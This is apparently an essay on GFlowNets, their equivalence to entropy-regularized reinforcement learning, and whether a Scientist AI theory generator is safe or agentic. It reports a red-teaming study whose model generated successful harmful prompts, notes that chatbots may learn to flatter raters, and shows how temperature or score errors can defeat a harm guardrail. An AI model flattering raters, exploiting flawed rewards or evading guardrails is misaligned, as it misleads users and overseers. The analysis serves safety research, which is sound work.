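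V = E[ log R(x) + Σ log P_B − Σ log P_F ]

Now let Q be the target probability of a path, R(x) times the product of its backward probabilities, divided by Z. These targets sum to 1 over all paths, and substituting them gives

V = log Z − E[ log( P_F(path) / Q(path) ) ]

The last term is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, and zero only when the distributions agree. So V can't exceed log Z, and it reaches log Z only when every path has its target probability, as the trajectory-balance equation requires. By the same argument, the maximum of V from a later partial theory s is log F(s).

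The calculation gives the right numbers for the two-claim example. With an equal split, adding the first claim subtracts nothing from the reward, because a theory with one claim has only one possible predecessor. Adding the second subtracts log 2. The path a, b, stop therefore has a total reward of log 5 − log 2 = log 2.5, and the two paths to this theory each carry half of its weight of 5. At {a}, stopping carries weight 2 and adding b carries 2.5, so the value is log 4.5 and the probability of stopping is 2/4.5, or 0.444, which matches the flow table. The value at the start is log 10, about 2.30.

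It helps to see how other policies score on this reinforcement learning problem:

| Policy | Chance of proposing both claims | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| GFlowNet policy | 50% | 2.30 |
| Optimum without the correction | 67% | 2.25 |
| Uniform choice among available steps | 33% | 2.10 |
| Always both claims, in random order | 100% | 1.61 |

A policy that always proposes the best theory gets a lower return here than one that picks its steps at random, because the return includes so much credit for randomness. Tiapkin and colleagues also proved that a policy's shortfall from the optimal return is at least as large as the KL divergence between the distribution of theories it produces and the target distribution, so a nearly optimal policy samples theories nearly correctly.

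The result also changes how the early experiments should be interpreted. In 2021, Bengio and colleagues compared their method with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm now widely used on language models, and PPO did much worse. But they gave PPO no reward for intermediate steps, and they set its entropy weight to 0.5 on an artificial grid and to one millionth on molecules. There is no theoretical reason to expect those settings to produce the right distribution. Tiapkin and colleagues used the corrected reward with an existing reinforcement learning algorithm, Munchausen DQN. It converged faster on grids than the standard GFlowNet losses when all of them used the same fixed backward policy.

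Adapting PPO to GFlowNet training took longer. *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling* (Zykova-Myzina, Gritsaev et al., 2026) added the intermediate rewards and the full entropy term. This version converged faster than the standard GFlowNet losses on benchmarks ranging from synthetic problems to molecular graphs. PPO reuses each batch of paths for several updates, during which the policy drifts away from the one that produced the batch. The derivation calls for a KL term that accounts for this drift. With only that term removed, results got worse as the number of updates per batch grew.

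### The same losses under other names

The theorem compares the solutions of two problems, and two problems can share a solution while the methods for solving them have little in common. Here the methods match as well. *Path consistency learning*, which Nachum and colleagues published in 2017, trains a policy and a value estimate together. At the optimum of an entropy-regularized problem, any stretch of any path satisfies

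V(start) = sum over steps of [ reward − λ log P_F ] + V(end)

and path consistency learning minimizes the squared difference between the two sides. Put in the corrected reward, log P_B, set λ to 1 and write log F for V. The equation becomes

log F(start) + Σ log P_F = log F(end) + Σ log P_B

which is subtrajectory balance. Deleu and colleagues proved in 2024 that the two losses are equal up to the constant factor λ². Applied to whole paths, path consistency learning gives trajectory balance. Applied to single steps, it gives detailed balance, which corresponds to *soft Q-learning*, an established method that learns the long-run worth of each action.

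We can check this with the training update from the previous section. An untrained network with uniform choices and Z estimated at 1 gave the path a, b, stop a residual of −2.71. In path consistency, the network's value for the start is log 1 = 0, while the path's rewards of log 5 − log 2 and randomness credit of log 6 add up to 2.71. The two discrepancies differ only in sign, which squaring removes.

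This also applies to DAG-GFlowNet, the best-documented GFlowNet theory generator. Its flow-free loss is proportional to the loss of a form of soft Q-learning in which the reward for adding an arrow is the change in the graph's log score plus a backward-policy term. Its training procedure can therefore be described entirely in reinforcement learning terms.

Deleu and colleagues also compared the paired methods experimentally on small probabilistic models, five-variable causal graphs and evolutionary trees. For the trees, they measured the correlation between the log probability of each sampled tree and its score. Across six datasets, the correlations differed by at most 0.04 between trajectory balance and path consistency learning, and by at most 0.05 between detailed balance and soft Q-learning. Small gaps are expected because the paired methods arrange their networks differently.

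GFlowNet training is also related to *policy gradient* methods such as PPO, which adjust a policy directly toward higher expected return. Tiapkin and colleagues used their formula for V to show that when the training paths come from the current policy, the average trajectory-balance update points in the same direction as a policy-gradient update on the corrected problem. The learned log Z then serves as a *baseline*, a reference level subtracted from each path's return to reduce noise. When the training paths come from another source, such as a store of old paths, the two updates differ.

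The equivalence also explains why the losses use logarithms. Reinforcement learning adds rewards along a path, while a GFlowNet multiplies probabilities, and taking the logarithm turns that product into a sum. GFlowNet researchers had justified the logarithms only on numerical grounds.

GFlowNet researchers can now use almost any algorithm that supports entropy regularization. For example, *Improving GFlowNets with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2024) relies on the equivalence to apply tree search, the lookahead method associated with game-playing programs.

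### Theories that the generator can revise

The discussion so far assumes that no step removes a claim. If a generator could withdraw claims, its graph would have loops, and flow would no longer mean quite the same thing. *Revisiting Non-Acyclic GFlowNets in Discrete Environments* (Morozov, Maksimov and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. A generator enters state b and moves to c, where it finishes half the time and returns to b the other half. The probability that it ever enters b from outside is 1, and the probability that it ever returns from c is 0.5, so the flow into b adds up to 1.5. The flow out of b is only 1, because that is the probability that the generator ever moves from b to c, however many times it does so.

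Defining flow as the expected number of visits restores the balance. On average, the generator returns from c once, so it arrives at b twice and leaves b twice. With this definition, Morozov and colleagues extended the equivalence with entropy-regularized reinforcement learning to graphs with cycles. The original proof does not carry over because it works backward by induction from finished objects, and a loop has no last state to start from.

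With cycles, a policy can repeat a loop any number of times, so a generator could sample the right theories but take very long to finish each one. The expected path length is finite if the backward policy is fixed and gives every possible step a nonzero probability. If training also adjusts the backward policy, the designer has to discourage long paths separately.

### Where GFlowNets still differ

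The equivalence holds under conditions that most reinforcement learning does not meet, and some of them matter for safety.

One is the entropy weight, which practitioners usually tune and set far below 1 to encourage some exploration. A theory generator needs a weight of exactly 1. If the tolls are scaled to match, a weight of λ makes the policy sample in proportion to R(x) raised to the power 1/λ, and the posterior requires an exponent of 1. At λ = 0.5 the two-claim generator would propose both claims 74 percent of the time, and at λ = 0.1 more than 99.9 percent. Lowering the weight thus shifts the policy from sampling toward maximizing. GFlowNet researchers make the same shift when they want better molecules. Tiapkin and colleagues, for example, raised the molecule reward to powers between 4 and 16. That is reasonable for drug discovery, but it would make a theory generator overconfident.

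The corrected reward is also unusual because part of it, log P_B, accounts for the orders in which a theory can be constructed and does not measure the theory's quality. A designer can change this term by choosing another backward policy without changing the probabilities of the finished theories. Someone who tried to infer what the system "wants" from the step rewards would therefore mostly be looking at an arbitrary design choice.

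The theorem doesn't cover a learned backward policy, as Gritsaev and colleagues note when they restate it. If the backward policy P_B changes during training, the rewards change too. Tiapkin and colleagues suggest viewing this as a game in which one player chooses the rewards while the other looks for a good policy under them, but they leave the theory for later work. Many practical GFlowNets do train the backward policy, so the claim that GFlowNet training is reinforcement learning strictly applies only to those that don't. I don't think this gap matters much, because the theorem applies again if the backward policy is frozen at any point.

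The environment also differs. Adding claim a to a draft always produces the draft with claim a in it. The effect of every step is known in advance, and nothing outside the computer affects the result. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, developed around agents whose actions have uncertain effects in a world they have to discover. In *GFlowNet Foundations*, Bengio and colleagues describe GFlowNet actions as internal, comparable to the steps a thinker takes to work something out. Deleu and colleagues limit their mathematical results to deterministic environments and report that there is no consensus on how to guarantee the right distribution when steps have random effects and the same object can be built in several ways.

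So GFlowNet training with a fixed backward policy is a narrow kind of reinforcement learning. It differs from reward maximization in its objective and from most applications of reinforcement learning in where the actions take place.

### Chatbots match a distribution too

Bengio's group contrasts reward matching with reward maximization and classes the theory generator's training as reward matching. The equivalence is awkward for the safety argument because one of the most common ways of training chatbots is also reward matching.

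In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they prefer, and training adjusts the language model to produce answers that score well. Left alone, this would ruin the model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the best policy for a plain reward puts all its probability on the top-scoring text, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the original model, β times the KL divergence between the new model and the old. The optimum is then

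P(y) = P₀(y) × exp( r(y) / β ) / Z

where P₀(y) is the original model's probability of text y and r(y) is its reward. The proof is the one given above for GFlowNets, with the original model in place of the backward policy.

Suppose the original model answers a question bluntly 90 percent of the time and politely 10 percent, and the reward model scores the blunt answer 0 and the polite one 2. With β = 1, the optimal model is polite 45 percent of the time. With β = 0.2, it is polite 99.96 percent of the time, and the blunt answer disappears completely only if there is no penalty.

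The formula has the form of Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the likelihood. Korbak and colleagues argue that the procedure is really inference and conclude that "reinforcement learning" is a misleading name for it. They attribute its success to distribution matching, because maximizing reward without it degrades the model, while other distribution-matching methods work well without maximizing reward. Their argument relies on the same identity that Tiapkin's group used to show that a sampling method is reinforcement learning.

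Language models also write from left to right, so each text has exactly one construction path and needs no correction. Even according to the 2021 paper, the equivalence holds in this case. A chatbot at the optimum of penalized preference training is therefore a correctly trained GFlowNet whose reward is P₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β).

Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models with the trajectory-balance loss and that reward in *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*. The paper, which Yoshua Bengio co-authored, calls trajectory balance a "diversity-seeking RL objective". The loss can be computed on paths from any source, so some processors could generate answers continuously while another trained on the stored results. In a test on summarizing Reddit posts, a small model trained this way won 86 percent of comparisons judged by a larger reward model. Training with PPO gave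 the same win rate and kept the model about as close to the original.

Bartoldson and colleagues also used the method for *red-teaming*, in which one model learns to write prompts that draw harmful responses from another. The purpose was defensive, but the trained model generated attacks, sampling them in proportion to a reward. In the larger of their two setups, between 95 and 98 percent of its prompts succeeded.

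*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) applies the identity beyond text, to the trajectories of language model agents, so the "posterior" is a distribution over courses of action. *SkillFlow* (2026) uses GFlowNet training to orchestrate agents and includes its own proof that this training is equivalent to entropy-regularized reinforcement learning. All these systems match a distribution, so matching a distribution can't by itself make a theory generator safe.

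Real chatbots may never reach the optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) accepts the Bayesian reading for training that converges, but notes that in practice an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping early. Bartoldson and colleagues add that the usual algorithms can lose diversity during training and get stuck. Real GFlowNets miss their targets too, so if imperfect training disqualifies the chatbot as a distribution matcher, it also casts doubt on whether the theory generator is one.

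### What the target distribution means

A better reply is to compare the distributions that the systems match. A theory generator's target is the posterior, which follows from the prior, the likelihood and the data. Any deviation from it is an error, which can be measured on small problems, as in the five-variable tests of DAG-GFlowNet.

A chatbot's target has no such standing, because no fact about the world makes 45 percent politeness correct and 99.96 percent wrong. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) observe in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* that the target results from the reward and the penalty instead of being chosen explicitly, and that β has no clear meaning. The "evidence" in this version of Bayes' rule is a prediction of human approval, and people disagree about what to approve. In two studies that Korbak and colleagues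 cite, pairs of annotators agreed only 68 and 72 percent of the time.

The source of the reward matters even more. DAG-GFlowNet's score depends on a formula and a fixed table of measurements, which proposing a different graph can't change. A chatbot's reward comes from people's reactions to text, so answers that flatter or mislead the raters can score higher than honest ones. A model trained to sample answers in proportion to that reward would reproduce the flattery. According to this reply, the theory generator's advantage is that its reward measures fit to data and its actions only edit a draft.

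The reply works well for causal graphs but is harder to defend for theories in ordinary language. No formula gives the probability of a set of measurements under a paragraph of English. A neural network would have to estimate it, and a learned likelihood, like a learned reward model, can have errors that the generator learns to exploit. The balance losses don't prevent this, because they apply to any positive reward. The same trajectory-balance code that samples causal graphs from a posterior will sample attack prompts if someone supplies a toxicity score as the reward. The case for safety therefore has to rest on how designers compute the reward and what they connect the generator to.

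## What changes when a system samples in proportion to reward instead of maximizing it?

A system that samples theories in proportion to reward still generates some that score below the best. In the Scientist AI proposal, Bengio and colleagues argue that this makes the system safer, because a danger that only some theories predict still counts when their predictions are averaged. A system that maximizes reward can drop a theory that predicts the danger without lowering its score, and which theory it keeps may depend on the random seed used in training.

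The argument also applies to instructions. A rule against deleting user data may or may not cover backups, and a system that settles on one reading may choose the wrong one. Bengio and colleagues want the system to average over the readings too, so that a guardrail can reject an action even if it is dangerous under only some sufficiently plausible readings of a safety rule.

All this depends on the dissenting theory having roughly the right weight. A change in the exponent, an error in the score or a gap in training can each push that weight close to zero.

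### From matching to maximizing by degrees

Raising the rewards to a power β above 1 shifts a GFlowNet from sampling toward maximizing. Researchers often call 1/β the *temperature*, so a low temperature means a high power. The earlier two-claim example, with rewards of 1, 2, 2 and 5, shows how the power affects a warning. Suppose an action does harm only if claim a is true and claim b is false. Only the theory {a} predicts the harm, and it has 20 percent of the posterior.

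| Power β | Share of the best theory | Reported chance of harm | Chance that ten proposals include {a} |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% | 89% |
| 2 | 74% | 12% | 71% |
| 4 | 95% | 2.4% | 22% |
| 8 | 99.9% | 0.07% | 0.7% |

A guardrail that blocks any action with more than a 5 percent chance of harm would stop this action at powers 1 and 2 but allow it at power 4, even though the data, theories and training loss are the same in every row. A power below 1 causes the opposite error, giving weak theories too much weight.

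In the first GFlowNet paper, Bengio and colleagues trained one molecule generator on R and another on R⁴, and the second produced more high-scoring molecules. *SkillFlow* describes β as the control that trades diversity against quality. In the Scientist AI proposal, Bengio and colleagues note that changing the temperature can turn GFlowNets into approximate optimizers. They mention this while discussing how a system could spend extra time looking for short explanations that make its answer to a particular question more certain.

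That use isn't necessarily dangerous if a separate component evaluates the theories afterwards, as in LawZero's 2026 design. But a later component can't evaluate a theory that the generator never proposed, and at power 4, ten proposals will probably not include the warning.

### When the score is wrong

Matching also reduces the damage from an error in the score, but only up to a point. Suppose there are a million sound theories that each score 1, and one flawed theory that a faulty scoring program gives a million. A maximizer generates the flawed theory every time, while a matcher generates it half the time, because the sound theories together have as much reward as the flawed one. If every sound theory predicts harm and the flawed one predicts safety, the estimated risk is zero with the maximizer and 50 percent with the matcher.

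A larger error removes most of this protection. If the program scores the flawed theory at a billion instead of a million, the matcher reports a risk of 0.1 percent. Raising the power applied to the score has a similar effect. With the original score and a power of 2, the sound theories together get about one proposal in a million.

Errors this large are easy to make when scoring theories, because a likelihood is usually a product of one term per data point. If a scoring network overestimates each term by 1.4 percent, it overestimates the likelihood of 1,000 measurements by a factor of about a million.

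Bengio and colleagues describe a related problem in systems that plan using a learned model of the world. If the model is overconfident, the planner can find "false treasures" that exist only in the model. They address this by representing uncertainty about the model itself. Matching alone doesn't remove false treasures, since a matcher samples them in proportion to their apparent value. A matcher is also meant to find every way to get a high reward, so a well-trained one would find many flaws in the model where a maximizer might settle on one.

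In drug discovery, proposing varied molecules helps protect against a flawed score. Jain and colleagues give the example of a score that estimates how strongly a molecule binds to a target protein. The estimate has errors and leaves out much of what matters. For example, a molecule that binds strongly to the target may also bind to many other proteins and be toxic. A varied batch is more likely to contain something useful, and a laboratory can test the batch and discard the failures. If a theory generator's proposals go straight into an average, no such test removes the bad ones.

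### The first tests on grids and molecules

In 2021, Bengio and colleagues tested whether GFlowNets produce this variety. Their artificial test used a four-dimensional grid of 4,096 cells, with 16 regions of high reward near the corners and little reward in between. The grid was small enough to compute the target distribution exactly. The GFlowNet's samples came close to that distribution and covered all 16 regions. A Markov chain method needed exponentially more samples to reach similar accuracy. PPO also found every region, but much more slowly.

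The molecule test was far larger, with up to 10¹⁶ states. Each method assembled molecules from building blocks, and a neural network estimated how well each molecule would bind to a particular protein. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match, the average similarity among each method's 1,000 best molecules was 0.44 for the GFlowNet, 0.62 for PPO, and 0.59 for MARS, a Markov chain method designed for molecules. The GFlowNet also found more than 1,500 distinct molecular skeletons with a predicted score above 8, while MARS found fewer than 100.

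These results are good evidence that a GFlowNet can find more varied solutions than the alternatives as people ran them in 2021. They are weaker evidence about the objective itself, because PPO lacked the reward correction that would have given it the same target distribution.

In another of their experiments, the GFlowNet trained against a fast but imperfect scoring network that had learned from 2,000 molecules. A slower docking simulation then checked 200 of the GFlowNet's proposals, and the scoring network learned from the results before the next round. According to the simulation, the GFlowNet consistently found better molecules than MARS. PPO's training was too unstable to compare. This supports the hedge that Jain and colleagues describe, in which something outside the generator keeps correcting the score.

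### Language models and a flawed reward

*Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (Hu, Jain et al., 2023) compared the two approaches on GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters. The simplest task was to generate a random integer drawn uniformly between 0 and 100. The original model strongly favored some numbers. After PPO training, it gave valid numbers, but the distribution was still badly skewed. If every valid number earns the same reward, changing the mix of numbers doesn't increase the total reward. With GFlowNet training, the KL divergence from the uniform distribution fell from 3.37 to about 0.0001.

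The two objectives differ most clearly when several outputs tie for the highest reward. A system that maximizes reward can produce them in any proportion, while one that samples in proportion to reward is trained to produce them equally often.

A harder task required the model to solve sums such as 8 + 7 + 2 + 7 by writing out the steps, with a calculator that handled two numbers at a time. The training problems had three or four numbers. The percentages of correct answers were:

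| Training method | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFlowNet | 95.2 | 75.4 | 40.7 |
| Supervised training on worked solutions | 72.1 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
| PPO | 30.6 | 13.7 | 5.6 |
| GFlowNet without worked solutions to start from | 22.6 | 5.8 | 3.4 |

The reward was a language model's estimate of how probable the steps and the answer were, and it wrongly gave high scores to text that merely repeated the question. After PPO training, the model repeated the question and never called the calculator properly. Hu and colleagues conclude that matching the whole distribution made the GFlowNet robust to the flawed reward.

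Their own examples make this explanation doubtful. For 8 + 7 + 2 + 7, the repeated question had a log reward of −2.39 and the correct steps had −11.72, so the reward for the useless output was about 11,000 times higher. In the other two examples, it was about 870 times and 2 million times higher. A generator that sampled exactly in proportion to this reward would almost never solve these sums correctly, unless there were thousands of other sound solutions whose rewards added up. The trained model did write the correct steps, so it was probably far from sampling in proportion to the reward.

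The last row of the table suggests a better explanation. Hu and colleagues began training with 50 correct worked solutions in the GFlowNet's store of past paths. Without them, the GFlowNet did worse than PPO at every length. These examples seem to have kept training focused on sound solutions and away from the flaw. If so, the model was protected because its sampling didn't fully match the reward, and longer training might have made it worse.

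In the Scientist AI argument, Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to make a matcher more trustworthy, because it brings the network closer to the one correct distribution. By contrast, more computing power can help a maximizer discover harmful ways to score well. Their expectation is reasonable when the score is the true prior times the true likelihood, but if the score is wrong, more computing power brings the matcher closer to the wrong distribution.

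Subtler errors in the score have the same effect. The GFlowNet's remaining mistakes were mostly missing or miscopied numbers and wrong signs. Hu and colleagues suspect that the reward model rated solutions with these mistakes as highly as correct ones, so the generator learned to produce them too.

Another of their tests is closer to what a theory generator does. The model proposed short reasons why a film review was factual or opinionated, and a language model used each reason to classify the review. The final answer was a majority vote over ten reasons. With ten labeled reviews for training, this method was 71.4 percent accurate, compared with 64.3 percent for supervised training. With 50, supervised training was slightly ahead, at 89.7 percent to 87.7 percent.

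The vote itself contributed little. In a version that began without a stock of candidate reasons, Hu and colleagues found that using a single reason instead of a vote among ten lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 2.8 points, depending on the number of labeled reviews. Averaging may help more when a danger is rare but serious, as in the safety argument, but this experiment didn't test that.

### Matching on mathematics and code

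*FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) applied a version of the trajectory-balance loss to harder reasoning problems. It compared this method with PPO and with GRPO, a popular algorithm that samples several answers to each problem and makes the above-average ones more likely. With a 32-billion-parameter model, FlowRL averaged 48.4 percent on six mathematics benchmarks, against 43.3 for PPO and 38.3 for GRPO. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it averaged 35.6, against 32.0 for PPO and 32.5 for GRPO. FlowRL also led on three programming benchmarks. It scored lower than PPO and GRPO on problems from the 2023 AMC mathematics competition, with both sizes of model.

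Zhu and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o-mini rate the diversity of solutions to competition problems, and FlowRL's solutions scored nearly twice as high as PPO's. It is less clear that diversity caused FlowRL's higher accuracy. If it did, one might expect FlowRL's lead to grow when a model gets 16 attempts at a problem and needs only one success. But on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, FlowRL's lead over PPO was smaller with 16 attempts (1.8 points) than in average accuracy (2.3 points).

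Engineering details also had a large effect. FlowRL includes a correction for training on answers generated by a slightly older version of the model. Without it, the smaller model's average score fell by 8.9 points, nearly three times FlowRL's lead over GRPO on that model.

FlowRL is also closer to a maximizer than the term "distribution matching" suggests. Its stated target multiplies the original model's probability of an answer by exp(15r), where r is the reward after rescaling within a group of eight answers. If half the answers in a group are correct, this factor is more than a trillion times larger for a correct answer than for a wrong one.

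The loss that Zhu and colleagues used in training favors high-reward answers even more strongly than their stated objective does. To keep training stable, it divides the log probability of an answer by the answer's length but leaves the reward r undivided. Setting this loss to zero gives an exponent of 15r times the length, apart from the normalizing term. For two answers of 1,000 tokens each (a token is a word or piece of a word), the relative weight is therefore the one from the stated objective raised to the power of 1,000.

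Such a sharp target gives almost no probability to low-scoring answers. It can still preserve variety among answers of similar length that score equally well, as in the random-number test. That is probably the useful kind of variety for mathematics, and the sharp target helped there. When Zhu and colleagues reduced the factor from 15 to 5, the smaller model's average fell to 31.3 percent, below both PPO and GRPO. A theory generator, by contrast, must also keep theories that score somewhat lower than the best one.

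Training runs of this kind may be too short for the model to match the reward distribution. *GFlowRL* (2026) tests several algorithms on an artificial target with three separate peaks. After 100 steps, GRPO fitted the target best. By 500 steps, about as long as many training runs for mathematical reasoning, GRPO had begun to concentrate on a single peak. But the learned log Z in FlowRL had not yet made a significant difference, since FlowRL behaved much like a version that used a random value instead.

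### Theories that training never reaches

A network can reach zero training loss and still miss some theories. In the earlier two-claim example, it may never propose {a} if training never follows the path that adds a and then stops. The reported chance of harm then falls from 20 percent to zero, as it would with a maximizer.

Bengio and colleagues accept that no feasible amount of training can rule this out. They compare the search to looking for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. Familiar terrain can suggest where to look next, but proving that no mountain is missing would require visiting every spot. They suggest giving the system all existing human theories as hypotheses, so that it at least considers what scientists already know. Hu's worked solutions suggest that good starting examples can help a great deal, though such examples would not help with a danger that nobody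 has yet imagined.

For smaller errors around theories the system has found, Bengio and colleagues propose estimating how far off its probabilities might be. A guardrail could then apply a stricter threshold when those probabilities seem unreliable. This is a reasonable precaution, but it depends on some sign of the error, and there may be none if the system has missed a theory entirely.

*Mixture of GFlowNets* (2026) explains that the number of attempts needed to find a missing theory rises exponentially with the number of unlikely steps on the path to it. If a theory needs three claims in a row, each of which the sampler adds only 1 percent of the time, the sampler will reach it about once in a million attempts. The paper proposes training several samplers and encouraging them to miss different theories, so that a theory is lost only if all of them miss it.

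*Secrets of GFlowNets' Learning Behavior* (2025) derives a bound on the number of samples needed for a given accuracy. The bound grows with the gap between the training samples and the target distribution, and it quadruples when the permitted error is halved. *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (2026) relates the expected balance loss to the mismatch between the generator's output and its target, and analyzes how fast training converges. These results make the loss more informative, but only if the sampled paths include the theories the generator misses.

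Experiments confirm that trained GFlowNets do not match their targets exactly. *Improving GFlowNets with Monte Carlo Tree Search* compares samples with the exact target on small grids. Adding a lookahead search to an already trained network brought its samples closer to the target, so the network had not matched it perfectly. The same search helped on strings with up to about 2 × 10²² possible states, although some of the gains were small. *Avoid What You Know* (2026) shows that, on a ring-shaped target, a GFlowNet that explored by taking occasional random steps oversampled a region it had learned well and misrepresented other regions of high probability.

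When there are too many possible objects, developers can't compare every object's probability with its target. *GFlowState* (2026), a paper on a tool for visualizing GFlowNet training, describes a common substitute. Developers take a reference set of objects, estimate how likely the generator is to produce each one, and calculate the correlation between the log probabilities and the log rewards. A high correlation suggests that the generator may be sampling in proportion to reward.

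This check can't reveal a theory that is missing from the reference set. It also can't distinguish a matcher from a partial maximizer. If a generator samples in proportion to R⁴, each log probability equals 4 log R minus a constant, so the correlation is still 1. The generator in the earlier example that reported a 2.4 percent chance of harm instead of 20 percent would therefore pass. Developers could catch this error by checking the slope of log probability against log R, which should be 1 but would be 4 here.

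### Variety in an agent

The experiments measured accuracy, variety and distance from a target distribution, but not agency. They didn't test whether a trained system prefers one state of the world to another, or would act to bring about the state it prefers.

Agents benefit from variety too, so varied outputs can't replace a test of whether a system is an agent. *SkillFlow* trains a supervisor model that chooses skills and instructs another model over many turns of a task. The supervisor learns to sample courses of action in proportion to a power of their reward. One stated advantage is that the agent keeps several good strategies and has a fallback when a tool changes. Keeping several possibilities can make a theory generator's answers more cautious, but it can also make an agent harder to stop, because blocking one plan leaves the others available.

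## Does choosing its steps make the generator an agent?

The generator chooses each step from several options, and training shaped those choices with a reward. It also takes early steps because of where they can lead. A chess program trained by reinforcement learning has the same features, and most people would call it an agent, so it seems the generator must be one too.

All three premises are true of a trained GFlowNet, at least in some sense. The step from them to the conclusion is weak, because some plain calculations also have the features they describe, and nobody calls those calculations agents.

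### A lookup table with the same features

A programmer can write a sampler that involves no learning by putting the four rewards of the two-claim example (1, 2, 2 and 5) in a table. Theories containing claim a have 7 of the 10 units of reward, so the program adds a first with probability 0.7, and it calculates the other probabilities in the same way. Its policy is identical to that of a perfectly trained GFlowNet that assigns all of the reward for {a, b} to the route through {a}. If choosing its steps makes the GFlowNet an agent, then this program is an agent too.

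Reward also affects the program's choices. If the reward for both claims fell from 5 to 1, the program would choose *a* first only half the time. The GFlowNet learns its probabilities by trial and correction, while the program calculates them by addition. This difference concerns how the two systems came about, which only some definitions of agency take into account.

The premise about early steps is the most suggestive of agency. If a alone and b alone each had a reward of only 0.1, a GFlowNet that splits credit equally would still begin with one of them 84 percent of the time, and would then almost always add the other. It would pass through a poor theory to reach a good one, as a chess player gives up a pawn for a later attack. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) lists earlier definitions of agents, and one from Garrabrant fits this behavior. It describes agents as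 ways for the future to influence the past, through the agent's model of the future. The flow through {a} is a small model of the future in this sense because it sums up the rewards still within reach, but so are the totals that the table program adds up.

### The decision-theoretic agent

The 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues states the classical definition from decision theory, in which an agent is an entity capable of making choices. An agent is rational if it acts as though it has beliefs and preferences, and takes the actions that maximize its expected utility, where utility measures how much it prefers an outcome.

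The generator makes choices, but they don't maximize any interesting utility over finished theories. The expected utility of a mixture is the weighted average of the utilities of its parts, so a mixture can never beat its best part. A system that spreads its proposals over four theories could be maximizing utility only if it valued all four equally, and then any way of choosing among them would be optimal. The entropy bonus in the reinforcement learning version of the problem avoids this only by adding the policy's own randomness to the objective, and that randomness is a property of the policy rather than of the theory it produces.

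Bengio and colleagues don't require perfect maximization, since real actors only approximate it. Even so, the generator would be an unusual approximate maximizer. Its average reward in the two-claim example is 3.4, compared with 2.67 for random steps and 5 for always proposing both claims. Further training would move an approximate maximizer closer to 5, but it would leave a GFlowNet at 3.4 if the GFlowNet already matched its target distribution.

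### LawZero's three pillars

LawZero starts from the decision-theoretic idea of choice but makes agency a matter of degree. Fornasiere and colleagues define its three pillars as follows:

- *Affordances* delimit the actions available to a system. A scale can only display weights, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code.
- *Goal-directedness* is the capacity to hold preferences about the environment and to favor behavior that serves them. A goal-directed system breaks an initial symmetry by preferring one outcome in the environment to another, all else being equal.
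- *Intelligence* is the efficient acquisition and use of knowledge, through learning, memory and reasoning.

A system is agentic to the extent that it scores high on all three pillars. According to the 2025 proposal, eliminating any one pillar would mitigate most of the risk of losing control. Fornasiere and colleagues now make the more cautious claim that removing one pillar substantially reduces the risks.

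A generator that can only add a claim or stop has few affordances, but it may become very intelligent. Whether it is an agent therefore depends mostly on its goal-directedness, which both documents explain with the example of a classifier, a system that sorts cases into classes. A classifier trained by log likelihood, which rewards it for giving high probability to the correct class, has no preference, because that objective follows naturally from making observations. A classifier does have a preference if it gives double weight to one class.

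If the true probability of the favored class is p, the ordinary classifier's optimal output is p. Doubling the weight of that class raises the optimal output to 2p/(1 + p), so 50 percent becomes 67 percent and 20 percent becomes 33 percent.

A designer can do the same to a GFlowNet. Doubling the reward for b alone raises its share of the proposals from 20 to 33 percent. The share of {a}, the only theory that predicted harm in the earlier guardrail example, falls from 20 to 17 percent. By LawZero's criterion, the altered generator has a preference and the original has none, although both choose their steps in the same way. This definition therefore depends on whether the reward departs from the posterior, not on whether the generator chooses its steps.

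One difficulty is defining a neutral reward. Because the prior depends on a theory's length, a notation that happens to express b in one fewer bit also doubles b's weight. Somebody has to choose the notation, and Bengio and colleagues call this choice important. They leave open whether the Bayesian approach is neutral enough about the choice of theories. A factor of two matters little once there is plenty of data, but the generator's output alone wouldn't show whether it came from an innocent choice of notation or from someone who wanted to favor b.

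The classifier example also blurs the difference between favoring a description of the world and favoring an outcome in the world. A classifier that gives double weight to "tumor" reports more tumors, but nothing in its training favors patients having them. Similarly, the altered generator favors a description in which b is true, which is different from favoring a world in which b is true. LawZero's definition mentions outcomes in the environment, so read strictly, it requires a preference about the world itself.

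LawZero doesn't claim that the generator is completely neutral. Fornasiere and colleagues require that only of the estimator, and accept that the generator may sometimes produce misleading or self-serving arguments. When the podcast host Rob Wiblin asked whether the Scientist AI was more consistent with agency than people had realized, Bengio agreed. He said he could have explained this better, because his talks had focused on predictors without agency or hidden goals.

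### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett took a more pragmatic view, known as the *intentional stance*. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) summarizes it as the view that we are justified in ascribing goals and other mental states to a system when doing so helps us predict its behavior.

Saying that the two-claim generator wants the best theory helps only a little in predicting its output, because that description predicts both claims every time and is right half the time. Saying that the generator samples in proportion to reward predicts all four frequencies exactly, without mentioning a goal.

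Ascribing a goal to the generator is more useful when the observer knows less or the generator's target is sharper. Someone who knows roughly which causal graphs fit a dataset can predict that DAG-GFlowNet will tend to propose those graphs, and can conveniently express this as "it is trying to fit the data." If a designer raises the rewards in the two-claim example to the eighth power, an observer who assumes "it wants the best theory" will predict the output correctly 99.9 percent of the time. The intentional stance provides no threshold between these cases at which a sampler becomes an agent.

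### Would it adapt if its actions had different effects?

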